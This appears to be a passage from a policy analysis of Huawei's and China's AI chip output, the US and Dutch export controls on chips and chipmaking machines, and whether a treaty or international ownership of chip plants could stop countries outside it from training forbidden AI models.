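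With only this memory and a little from a smaller producer, XMC, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028, when it would make just under a million H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, the gap stays above twentyfold. Epoch AI breaks the gap into two parts:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. In 2028 it has 11 times as much memory and gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total of about 100 times as much. Chinese memory production catches up rapidly over those two years, but Huawei loses much of the benefit because Nvidia's chips improve faster. The 2028 figures are especially uncertain because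 Nvidia has not settled how much memory its next chip, Rubin Ultra, will have, and reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte.

The speed of running a finished model is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic, so total memory bandwidth is a better measure of chip output for that use. By that measure, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

The 1% figure also leaves out chips that do not use HBM. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which Epoch AI thinks use memory similar to that in phones, probably from CXMT. The 950PR handles the stage in which a model reads a prompt, when slow memory matters less than when the model writes its answer. Together, the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output, more than four times as much as the 950DTs with Chinese HBM provide alone.

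In 2025 Patel and colleagues considered memory of this kind unsuitable for leading language models and expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without foreign HBM. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that Chinese memory makers are looking into a similar substitution, replacing HBM with large amounts of DDR5, the standard memory in servers. But Huawei's published specifications through 2029 do not include this substitution, and its later chips all need fast memory.

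### Why China could meet its own demand

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The forecast is based on orders already placed by companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. DeepSeek helped by tuning its V4 model, released in April, for Ascend chips. The revenue figures support Epoch AI's output estimates. Dividing revenue by Epoch's chip counts gives about $9,400 a chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026, a reasonable fall given that half the 2026 chips use cheaper memory.

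Estimates of how far Huawei has displaced Nvidia in China vary widely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share had dropped to zero. KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* cites a Bernstein forecast of 8% for 2026, and TrendForce (2026) expected domestic chips to take nearly 90% of the high-end market. Nvidia still had 34% in IDC's shipment data for the first half, ahead of Huawei's 28%. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones, and its count of all AI chips is not directly comparable with TrendForce's high-end share. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China but gave no figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

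*China's AI Accelerators*, an April 2026 Morgan Stanley note by Chan, Yu and colleagues, forecasts that the Chinese AI chip market will be worth $67 billion in 2030, with domestic suppliers providing 86% of it. Morgan Stanley had earlier forecast a domestic share of 76%, according to the Vietnamese site Index.vn. Chan and colleagues argue that buyers care mainly about the cost of running a model. They estimate that a data centre of Chinese chips could cost 30–60% less to own and run than one using Nvidia chips, and that the best Chinese chips match the Nvidia products sold in China on cost per unit of text. The note recommends shares in two Chinese chip designers, and the bank discloses that it seeks business from companies it covers.

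Bernstein is even more optimistic. It expects Chinese supply to grow from $16 billion in 2025 to $39 billion in 2027, then more than double to $91 billion in 2028, when Chinese demand would be $88 billion, according to the technology site Aigazine. In an earlier report, *中国AI芯片大报告*, Bernstein had expected the shortage to end by 2027, but it now expects Chinese suppliers to meet only 57% of demand that year. Xu still says Huawei can't meet demand at home and so has no plans to export in quantity.

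A country can meet its own demand with a small share of world output if its market is small and its chips are weak for their price. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys 3.4 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on Huawei's 950DT. At that ratio, if Chinese buyers spent $10 billion on AI chips, 86% of it on Chinese ones, and American buyers spent $70 billion on Nvidia's, Chinese chips would provide only about 3% of the computing power bought in the two countries. They would provide 64% of the computing power bought in China, because the other 14% of the money would go on chips with more computing power per dollar.

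Huawei's expected revenue and output in 2026 imply a price of about $13,600 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the $91 billion in Bernstein's forecast would buy 6.7 million H100-equivalents, about 7% of the nearly 100 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. If the price halved by then, the share would be about 13%. Both results are several times what Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM would allow, so the two forecasts disagree about memory. But even if China filled its whole market in 2028, it would make perhaps a tenth as much computing power as Nvidia.

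Self-sufficiency rates also classify chips by the supplier's nationality rather than by where the chips are made. Chan and colleagues count Iluvatar, a Shanghai chip designer, as a domestic supplier, although TSMC makes some of its chips within the limits of American export rules. An international owner of TSMC could stop that production, so the rates overstate how many chips China could make outside an ownership agreement.

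### What would raise Huawei's share

Huawei's output is its supply of usable HBM multiplied by its computing power per gigabyte, so matching Nvidia on only one of these would leave most of the gap. If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. If it kept its own memory supply but matched Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte, it would reach about 9% and need nine times as much processor capacity from SMIC. The table shows the effects of other changes, all in peak computing power.

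| What changes | Year | Output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; only Chinese HBM | 2028 | Just under 1 million | 1% |
| Chinese firms ship 5 million chips as strong as the Ascend 960 | 2028 | 5 million | 5% |
| Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply | 2028 | 11 million | 11% |
| Huawei has enough HBM to use all of SMIC's advanced capacity | 2026 | 4 million | 17% |
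| Chinese HBM capacity grows eighteenfold from 2026 | 2030 | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The 5 million shipments are JPMorgan's forecast for all Chinese firms, up from about 1 million in 2025, according to ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million*. The assumption about their performance is generous, because many would be weaker chips from smaller designers. Epoch AI calls the smuggling case implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The 17% comes from an estimate by Patel and colleagues that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, instead of 300,000. Huawei could have reached that output only with a large supply of foreign HBM, so the estimate is a good measure of how much the memory shortage limits its production.

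The 2030 case assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month, though some forecasters expect 1.4 million, and that it devotes 30% of them to HBM. That much HBM would also shift the shortage to SMIC. A wafer of Ascend 950 dies holds about 21 H100-equivalents, and one made on N+4 might hold 25. Making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year would take 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips alone, at least twice the low estimate of what all of China's advanced fabs were producing in early 2026.

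Better software would help less. Raising the 910C's performance from 60% of an H100's in practice to the 80% it has on paper would increase its effective output by a third, and Nvidia's software is improving too. Chips from new capacity also take time to reach customers. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

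Epoch AI expects Nvidia's AI chip output to roughly double each year from 2026 to 2028. If that growth continued to 2030, Huawei's 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would be only 3–5% of Nvidia's output. But an international body that owned the leading plants might slow them down. If it held Nvidia's output at the 2026 level of 23 million, the same Huawei output would be between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's.

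## How export controls lengthen or shorten the lead

Huawei is short of foreign memory and SMIC has no EUV machines largely because the United States and its allies refuse to sell them. Governments can tighten or relax these export controls, so the length of the window depends partly on policy. Supporters say the controls keep Chinese chipmakers behind. ASML, which loses sales because of them, says they also push China to develop its own machines sooner. Both claims can be true, because a control can hold back SMIC's current chips while giving a Chinese toolmaker its first customers.

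### From the EUV block to the MATCH Act

ASML has never sold an EUV machine in China. Some accounts date the export block to 2018, when SMIC reportedly ordered one, but IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) dates it to 2019. That year the United States added Huawei to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. It added SMIC in 2020 and YMTC in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

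In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. It then updated its chip controls every year until December 2024, when it restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* finds no substantive update after that.

The Dutch government requires export licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, and on 7 September 2024 it took over licensing of the older NXT:1970i and 1980i from Washington, according to TNW. A licence requirement is much weaker than the EUV block, and China still accounted for 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or nearly €11 billion. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20% of a larger total in 2026, or roughly €9 billion.

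The only big relaxation of the controls came on 8 December 2025, when the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. McGuire calculates that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell in China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In July a Commerce official told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing had been blocking the purchases to protect Chinese suppliers but relented by 19 August, when ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Nvidia has since stopped the sales.

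If each approved chip had the computing power of an H100, the approved chips together would provide about as much as Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 chips. The 20,000 delivered would provide about 2% of that.

Congress is trying to write the controls into law. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would have banned sales of immersion machines to anywhere in China. It also named five companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) whose plants would face tight limits on equipment, parts and servicing. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States imposed its own on their companies. A House committee approved a narrower version by 36 votes to 8.

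By 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that the bill had not yet become law and that negotiators had softened its servicing rule. Earlier drafts banned companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines, but the new version would require them to get American permission first.

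The Dutch government has rejected the US bill, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." No international body could own ASML without Dutch consent, and a government that resents American control over ASML's sales may be harder to persuade to hand over the company.

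### What the controls have cost China

Without EUV, SMIC needs extra processing steps, and its customers pay for them. According to Tom's Hardware, industry sources cited by the Financial Times put SMIC's prices for 5- and 7-nanometre wafers 40–50% above TSMC's, and its yields at less than a third. If a third of SMIC's chips work and 80% of TSMC's do, a customer paying 45% more per wafer at SMIC would spend about 3.5 times as much on each working chip. Some of this difference comes from SMIC's small scale and shorter experience rather than the EUV block.

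The best testimony from inside China comes from DeepSeek, a chip user that McGuire reports has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model. DeepSeek has an interest in getting better chips, but its complaint fits the evidence that Huawei cannot meet demand. The engineers on the Shenzhen EUV prototype also had to salvage parts from old ASML machines, which suggests that the restrictions on components are an obstacle.

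SMIC's own complaints about equipment are weaker evidence. In November, its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, blamed uncertain delivery dates for some machines on a worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯趙海軍：預計2026年營收超過120億美元 年增近3成* (2026).

Announcing an export control before enforcing it gives buyers time to stock up. The controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took longer to work than their date suggests, because the stacks Samsung shipped before full enforcement kept Huawei supplied into 2026.

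McGuire estimates that if relaxed export rules had let Nvidia sell China 3 million H200s in 2026, the country would have gained more computing power than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. The chips would also have provided more than three times the computing power of Huawei's expected 2026 output. His estimate assumes that China would accept the chips, but it refused them for most of 2026.

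### SMIC's captive market

Controls that keep Chinese chip designers out of TSMC leave them with SMIC, and 2026 has been SMIC's best year. Its third-quarter revenue was a record $3.19 billion, up 33.9% from a year earlier, and 90.8% of it came from Chinese customers. SMIC expects revenue of more than $12 billion for the whole year, up nearly 30%. Zhao told analysts in August that SMIC's prices were still well below the industry's highest and that the company needed to negotiate "fairer pricing".

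凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) calculates that SMIC's revenue per wafer rose by about 11% in a year, partly because it sold a different mix of products. SMIC also ran its plants at 97.3% of capacity. Depreciation on buildings and machines makes up about 42% of its cost of sales and is the same whether or not the machines are busy, so profits rise quickly when plants are full. SMIC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 22.0% to 29.9% in a year.

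Most of this growth has come from less advanced chips. Zhao said the second-quarter surge was mainly in AI-related chips other than processors, such as power-management chips. TrendForce figures in 聯合新聞網's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元* show that SMIC's share of the world's contract chipmaking market stayed between 5.3% and 5.7% from 2022 to 2025. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, says the share stayed flat because most of the market's growth was in the advanced chips that SMIC struggles to make. Taiwan competes with SMIC, but the TrendForce figures support his explanation.

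Export controls also have not been enough to keep SMIC's plants busy. In early 2023, a few months after the October 2022 rules, SMIC was using only 68.1% of its capacity, and its net profit fell by more than 60% that year. Its recovery has coincided with a worldwide shortage in which TSMC is also raising prices.

Busy plants can even delay development. 聯合新聞網 reports that SMIC's margin rose in the third quarter mainly because the company ran fewer engineering and research wafers to fill urgent customer orders. SMIC planned to run more in the fourth quarter, so the delay was probably short, but test wafers will still need the same machines as customer orders.

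Profits from older chips can help SMIC's advanced lines indirectly, by paying for immersion machines that it can use for either. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), the MATCH Act's supporters want rules that apply to companies rather than individual plants, because Chinese firms could buy equipment for an old factory and move it to a newer one. SMIC spent $3.4 billion on new plant and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard (2026). At that rate, it would spend about a ninth as much as TSMC over the year.

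CXMT, which makes the memory whose short supply limits Huawei's output, may gain more from investors' enthusiasm for Chinese chips. It raised $8.6 billion in a Shanghai share listing in July. Some of that enthusiasm comes from the global memory shortage, which would have helped CXMT even without export controls.

### SMIC and the toolmakers before 2019

China wanted its own chip industry long before the main controls. SMEE, the "Made in China 2025" plan and SMIC's recruitment of Liang Mong Song all date from before 2019. The state was already subsidizing SMIC too, and Tung calculates that without the subsidies the company would have made an operating loss in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2023.

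SMIC's subsidies rose from $157 million in 2018 to $473 million in 2025, but its revenue also grew, so the increase may not be a response to export controls. The 2025 subsidy was about 5.1% of revenue, compared with 5.8% for the eight years together. Minority shareholders in SMIC's subsidiaries, which include national and local state funds, put a larger sum, $1.92 billion, into new plants in 2025. Comparing that sum with investment before 2019 would better test whether controls increased state funding, but Tung does not give the earlier figure.

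After the export controls began, Chinese toolmakers changed more than SMIC's subsidies did. Before 2019, SMEE could not sell its 193-nanometre prototype, and SMIC had little reason to risk its wafers on a domestic machine when it could buy from ASML. SMIC and Huawei are now testing a domestic immersion machine on production lines. According to Reuters, the Shenzhen EUV project also began around 2019, at about the time of the blocked sale and Huawei's blacklisting. The timing suggests that the controls gave toolmakers customers willing to accept a worse machine, which years of state plans had not done. But those plans might have produced a similar effort a few years later without the controls.

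Chinese state media sometimes make a different claim. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing research institute, told Ma that China's move to domestic chips was unstoppable whether Washington tightened or eased its controls. If he is right, tighter controls would not speed up the move much, and ASML's warning would be much weaker. The toolmakers' record suggests that ASML is closer to the truth.

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that limits on immersion machines "might slow down China" but would not stop it from building its own, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. He has a strong commercial interest, since he estimates that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

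Without the controls, SMIC would probably have EUV machines and be making 5-nanometre chips in volume by now, while SMEE might still be looking for buyers. China would be closer to the leading edge but would depend on ASML for parts, repairs and every new machine. An international owner of ASML could use that dependence. The controls have kept China further behind but have also given it reasons to remove the dependence before such an owner exists.

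### Tighter servicing rules and looser chip sales

A servicing ban could have a quicker effect than a ban on new machines. American toolmakers are already barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are not. IO+ says that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China and that yields would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, though it gives no source for the estimate. If poor maintenance cut the share of time SMIC's machines run from 75% to 50% and its yield from 30% to 20%, SMIC would make 56% fewer good chips.

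That loss might hardly affect Huawei's AI chips, because SMIC could still make every Ascend die that Huawei has memory for if it prioritized them over phone chips. The same deterioration at CXMT would do more damage, because memory is the scarcer input and stacking compounds small losses. If each layer survives the process 95% of the time, 66% of eight-layer stacks work, and at 90% only 43% do. A servicing ban would therefore reduce China's production share mainly by reducing CXMT's output. It would probably also delay N+4 beyond 2028, because that process is less tolerant of badly adjusted machines.

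A ban on new immersion machines would take longer to matter, since Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough for about three years of expansion. If a third of ASML's €9 billion in Chinese sales goes on immersion machines at about $90 million each, China buys more than 30 a year. China's own maker plans to make about 20 in 2027. If it doubled output every year and each machine did half the work of an ASML one, it would replace the lost imports in 2029. SMIC might run short of machines before then, but afterwards the ban would have little effect. The ban would also guarantee buyers for Chinese toolmakers, which could bring large-scale use of Chinese immersion machines forward by a year or two. It would speed up Chinese work on EUV much less, because China already cannot buy EUV machines and Beijing already treats developing them as urgent.

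Under the softened MATCH Act, both effects would depend on how many licences Washington granted. American officials could let ASML maintain machines at older plants but not at advanced ones, though this would be hard to enforce if chipmakers moved machines between plants.

Allowing more chip sales to China would affect its chip production less than its stock of computing power. Huawei cannot meet existing demand, so Nvidia could sell many H200s in China without taking orders from Huawei. Chinese technology executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence in June planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the next year, up from 30%. Probably only very large sales would reverse that shift, and Beijing could block them again. Plentiful Nvidia chips would, however, give developers less reason to adapt their models to Huawei's software, as DeepSeek did with V4. Less adaptation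 could slow improvements in the performance developers get from Huawei's Ascend chips.

The first-production date would probably not change, because SMIC develops its processes for both phone chips and AI processors. But imported H200s could train a forbidden model just as well as chips made in China. An international owner of TSMC could stop further deliveries but could not take back the chips already in Chinese data centres.

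## How much production outside the agreement would defeat it

In 100 days, about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips could complete a training run 25 times as large as GPT-4's, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 of these chips in 2026. An agreement to prevent all training runs of that size would probably already fail if it left China out, even though Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. An agreement meant only to keep its members ahead could survive much more outside production. Either kind would take years to negotiate, and outside production would grow in the meantime.

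### The draft treaty's chip article

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up an International Superintelligence Agency, ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored building. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each AI chip from the plants that make its processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), through testing, packaging and assembly, to a declared data centre. Any plant the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

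Members could normally sell AI chips to each other. Before allowing sales of chipmaking machines, the agency would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert them or leave the treaty. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor machines. In notes on *If Anyone Builds It*, the drafters explain that the rule for machines is stricter because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can supply chips for many years. They worry about a country that joins, builds a supply chain and then leaves.

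The draft covers much more than leading-edge chips. It counts any chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process as advanced, and members would need permission to sell even ordinary advanced chips to outsiders. It also treats improvements in making AI chips as restricted research, which the agency could supervise or ban. If China joined, that rule would cover SMIC's work on N+4 and the Shenzhen EUV prototype, as well as TSMC's next process.

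The drafters assume that the AI chip supply chain is narrow, with perhaps only two or three plants able to run the TSMC process used for most AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) finds it narrower than the nuclear supply chain. Each of the goods under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 makers, while many steps in AI chip production have one to three.

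Both counts cover suppliers to the world market and barely include SMIC and CXMT, the firms that matter if China stays out. Article VI could not cover their plants. The draft would then rely on refusing to sell China chips and machines, and on pressure such as sanctions. As a last resort, it allows "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

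### What ownership would add

Under the draft treaty, governments and companies keep their plants. Article XV lets a member withdraw on 12 months' notice, during which it must help the agency certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI afterwards. A government leaving to develop such AI would have little reason to comply, and it would still have its fabs, machines and engineers.

Unlike an inspector, an international owner could cap output, whereas the draft allows monitored production to grow without limit. It could also spread processor, memory and packaging plants across countries so that none had a complete set. It would employ the engineers and hold the process recipes. A government that wanted to break away would have to seize a plant openly and then run it without the owner's help.

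That would slow a breakaway but not prevent it, because the plants would still be standing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a related proposal by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, considers the harsher option of dismantling the chips and the supply chain. The researchers think a country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. They chose monitoring instead because it preserves safe uses of AI.

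Political scientists have a different reason to consider ownership. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Great powers, they add, have never accepted inspections as intrusive as those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out in regional powers. The International Monopoly they describe would need less inspection, but states would have to give up some sovereignty. They think it is too soon to tell whether it is more feasible than a non-proliferation treaty or a system of verified limits.

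The monopoly is defined as one organisation controlling "the cutting edge of AI technology". A rival with older chips would not end that control, because it would still be behind the cutting edge. It could, however, break the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, which is a fixed number.

### How many chips one training run needs

The sufficient quantity, the number of chips needed to train a forbidden model, follows from a short formula:

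chips = operations in the run ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds)

A chip that can do 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and achieves 30% of that, does about 2.1 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 240,000 of these chips.

The chip speed is that of the Ascend 910C, which Epoch AI counts as about 0.8 of an H100. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The assumed size of the run is 25 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4 and five times the 10²⁶ level that he described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny.

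The 30% is also an assumption, but a reasonable one. By DeepSeek's measure, a 910C achieves about three-quarters of the share of peak performance that an H100 does. The researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assume 50% for Nvidia's B200 when they estimate training costs. Three-quarters of that is 37.5%, which would lower the number of chips to about 190,000.

The table applies the same assumptions to runs of other sizes. Its last column compares each run with all of Huawei's expected 2026 output, which has the computing power of about 1.1 million 910Cs.

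| Training run | Operations | Ascend 910Cs for 100 days | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's limit | 10²⁴ | 480 | 0.04% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 0.9% |
| The example | 5 × 10²⁶ | 240,000 | 22% |
| Possible largest run in 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 96 million | About 90 times |

Huawei's 2026 chips could therefore do four runs of the example's size at once. Each run needs computing power equal to about 195,000 H100s, which is less than 1% of what Nvidia will make this year, so a producer with a seemingly negligible share of output can still make enough chips for one.

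Almost no outside production would be needed to defeat the draft treaty's own limit of 10²⁴ operations. A few hundred chips would be enough, and they could come from existing data centres. For this reason, the draft leaves a wide margin by limiting clusters to 16 H100s, which would need more than six years to reach 10²⁴ operations at 30% of peak speed.

The number of chips needed also falls as algorithms improve. The four researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall from 240,000 chips to 80,000 after one year, 27,000 after two and 9,000 after three. A single advance can also cause a large drop. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would reduce the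 240,000 chips to about 33,000.

To slow this decline, both proposals would restrict research on algorithms. The restriction would not bind a country outside the agreement, and that country could use everything published before the agreement began.

### What the example leaves out

Memory is the most serious omission. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so 240,000 chips need 1.9 million stacks, or 2.4 million if a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes. Huawei can supply that many in 2026 only because it still has foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 240,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT from Chinese HBM alone, which is coincidentally the same number of chips. Each 950DT has only about 60% of a 910C's computing power, so the run would take about 160 days instead of 100.

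Processor wafers limit the run less than memory does. At 16 good 910Cs a wafer, the run needs about 15,000 wafers, less than a month's work for SMIC at the low estimate of its capacity. An agreement that bought or monitored every processor fab but overlooked memory plants would not cover the scarcer input.

The chips also have to exchange data quickly. The 240,000 would fill 625 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, which each link 384 chips at full speed but connect to one another over a slower network. The Atlas 950 links many more chips, but traffic between distant ones shares connections that may be congested, and Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth figures needed to judge how much this matters. If poor networking halved the share of peak speed the chips reach, from 30% to 15%, the run would need 480,000 chips, more than all the 910Cs Huawei will make this year.

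Chips break down too. If each one failed on average once in five years, a group of 240,000 would lose one about every 11 minutes. Engineers can save their progress and replace the failed chip, but this takes time and spare chips. DeepSeek's failure to complete a run on Ascend chips suggests that Huawei's chips have worse problems than Nvidia's.

The estimate also leaves out factors that make the task easier. A developer willing to wait 300 days would need only 80,000 chips. Chips that China already has count too, including the 800,000 that Huawei made in 2025 and the Nvidia chips that China has bought or smuggled. For this reason, the four researchers propose finding and registering existing chips. They argue that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", even if new chips will soon outnumber existing ones.

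If memory, networking and breakdowns together tripled the requirement to 720,000 chips, one year of algorithmic progress at the historical rate would bring it back to 240,000. These omitted factors probably add a year or two to the time Chinese production needs to become sufficient, which makes little difference to an agreement meant to last for decades.

### Keeping a lead or halting a capability

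A good reply to all this is that frontier training keeps growing. Belfield cites a projection that the largest run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, 10,000 times GPT-4's. On the example's assumptions, that would take about 78 million H100-equivalents. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030 even if Chinese memory production grew as fast as in Epoch AI's most optimistic case, so one such run would need four to six years of output at that rate. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think AI production may tend towards market concentration, which would favour whoever is already ahead.

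This reply works for an agreement meant to keep a lead. Belfield, for example, proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. The partners would want their models to stay well ahead of anyone else's, and a rival that can train a 2026 model in 2030 does not threaten that lead. The partners should watch production share and the quality of outside chips.

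The reply fails if the aim is to halt development of a capability, because a halt also stops the frontier from growing. Suppose the owner of the plants froze training at its 2026 scale, and Huawei had 3.8% of the computing power used in the largest run, the same percentage as its output relative to Nvidia's. Huawei would then have about one twenty-sixth of the computing power it needed. If training became three times as efficient each year, it would catch up in three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27) without making another chip.

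If the forbidden capability is dangerous in itself, such as the ability to automate AI research, the agreement's only benefit is those three years of delay. Governments could use the time to prepare defences or persuade China to join, but the agreement's owners should not promise more than a delay.

### With China or without it

An agreement without China could still offer other countries a reason to join. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, only states with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. The draft treaty also rewards members, who can make and own chips without fear of attack. These incentives would matter less to China as it came to supply its own market, which several banks expect by about 2030.

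Leaving China out to preserve a technological lead might also make it try harder to produce its own leading-edge chips. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, warn that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. Beijing would probably see an international owner of TSMC and ASML that excluded China as a permanent embargo. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking a race. It warns that a race could end with a rival ahead, with a war, or with humans losing control of AI.

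If China joined, the agreement would cover SMIC, CXMT and Huawei's suppliers. If Taiwan, South Korea and Japan joined too, it would cover nearly every company now making or about to make 7-nanometre-class processors or HBM. The four researchers put the United States and China in charge of their proposed agreement because the two are the leading powers and host most frontier AI development. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Those estimates are for AI developers, not chipmakers, and a developer elsewhere would find it much harder to catch up without its own supply of chips. The researchers admit that their plan would give up America's lead in AI, which is a lot to ask of Washington.

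The main danger would then be a member leaving with its plants. Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese HBM will support just under a million H100-equivalents a year in 2028. If China withdrew then, it could make enough chips for the example's run in about ten weeks of production, or in little over a week if algorithms had improved ninefold since 2026. The first chips would take longer, since JP Morgan estimates that turning a blank SMIC wafer into a packaged Ascend takes about eight months. Counting the notice period, other members would have about a year to respond, but only if China kept producing under inspection during that period.

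International ownership could lengthen that time by keeping any one country's supply chain incomplete. That would require China to give up part of a chain it has spent years and tens of billions of dollars building, and the United States to give up its growing capacity in Arizona and elsewhere. Neither has shown any sign of accepting this.

### How long an agreement takes

Arms control treaties have taken three to 17 years from the start of talks to entry into force. The table also shows when a chip agreement would enter into force if its talks began in 2027 and went at the same pace.

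| Agreement | Talks or proposal | In force | Years | Same pace from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, on missile launchers | 1969 | 1972 | 3 | 2030 |
| IAEA statute | 1953 | 1957 | 4 | 2031 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1970 | 5 | 2032 |
| START, on nuclear warheads | 1982 | 1994 | 12 | 2039 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1997 | 17 | 2044 |

The agreements that were negotiated quickly required less. SALT I froze the number of launchers, which each side could count from satellites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly required countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for chips because it put inspectors into a large civilian industry, and it took the longest to negotiate. None of the five transferred ownership of an industry. The American plan of 1946 would have done so, but it had effectively failed less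 than seven months after Baruch presented it.

An owner would then have to take over the plants. Buying existing companies might take a year or two if governments cooperated. Building new plants to balance capacity between countries would take longer. TSMC was an experienced builder and had American government support, but its first Arizona fab took about four and a half years to go from announcement in May 2020 to volume production at the end of 2024.

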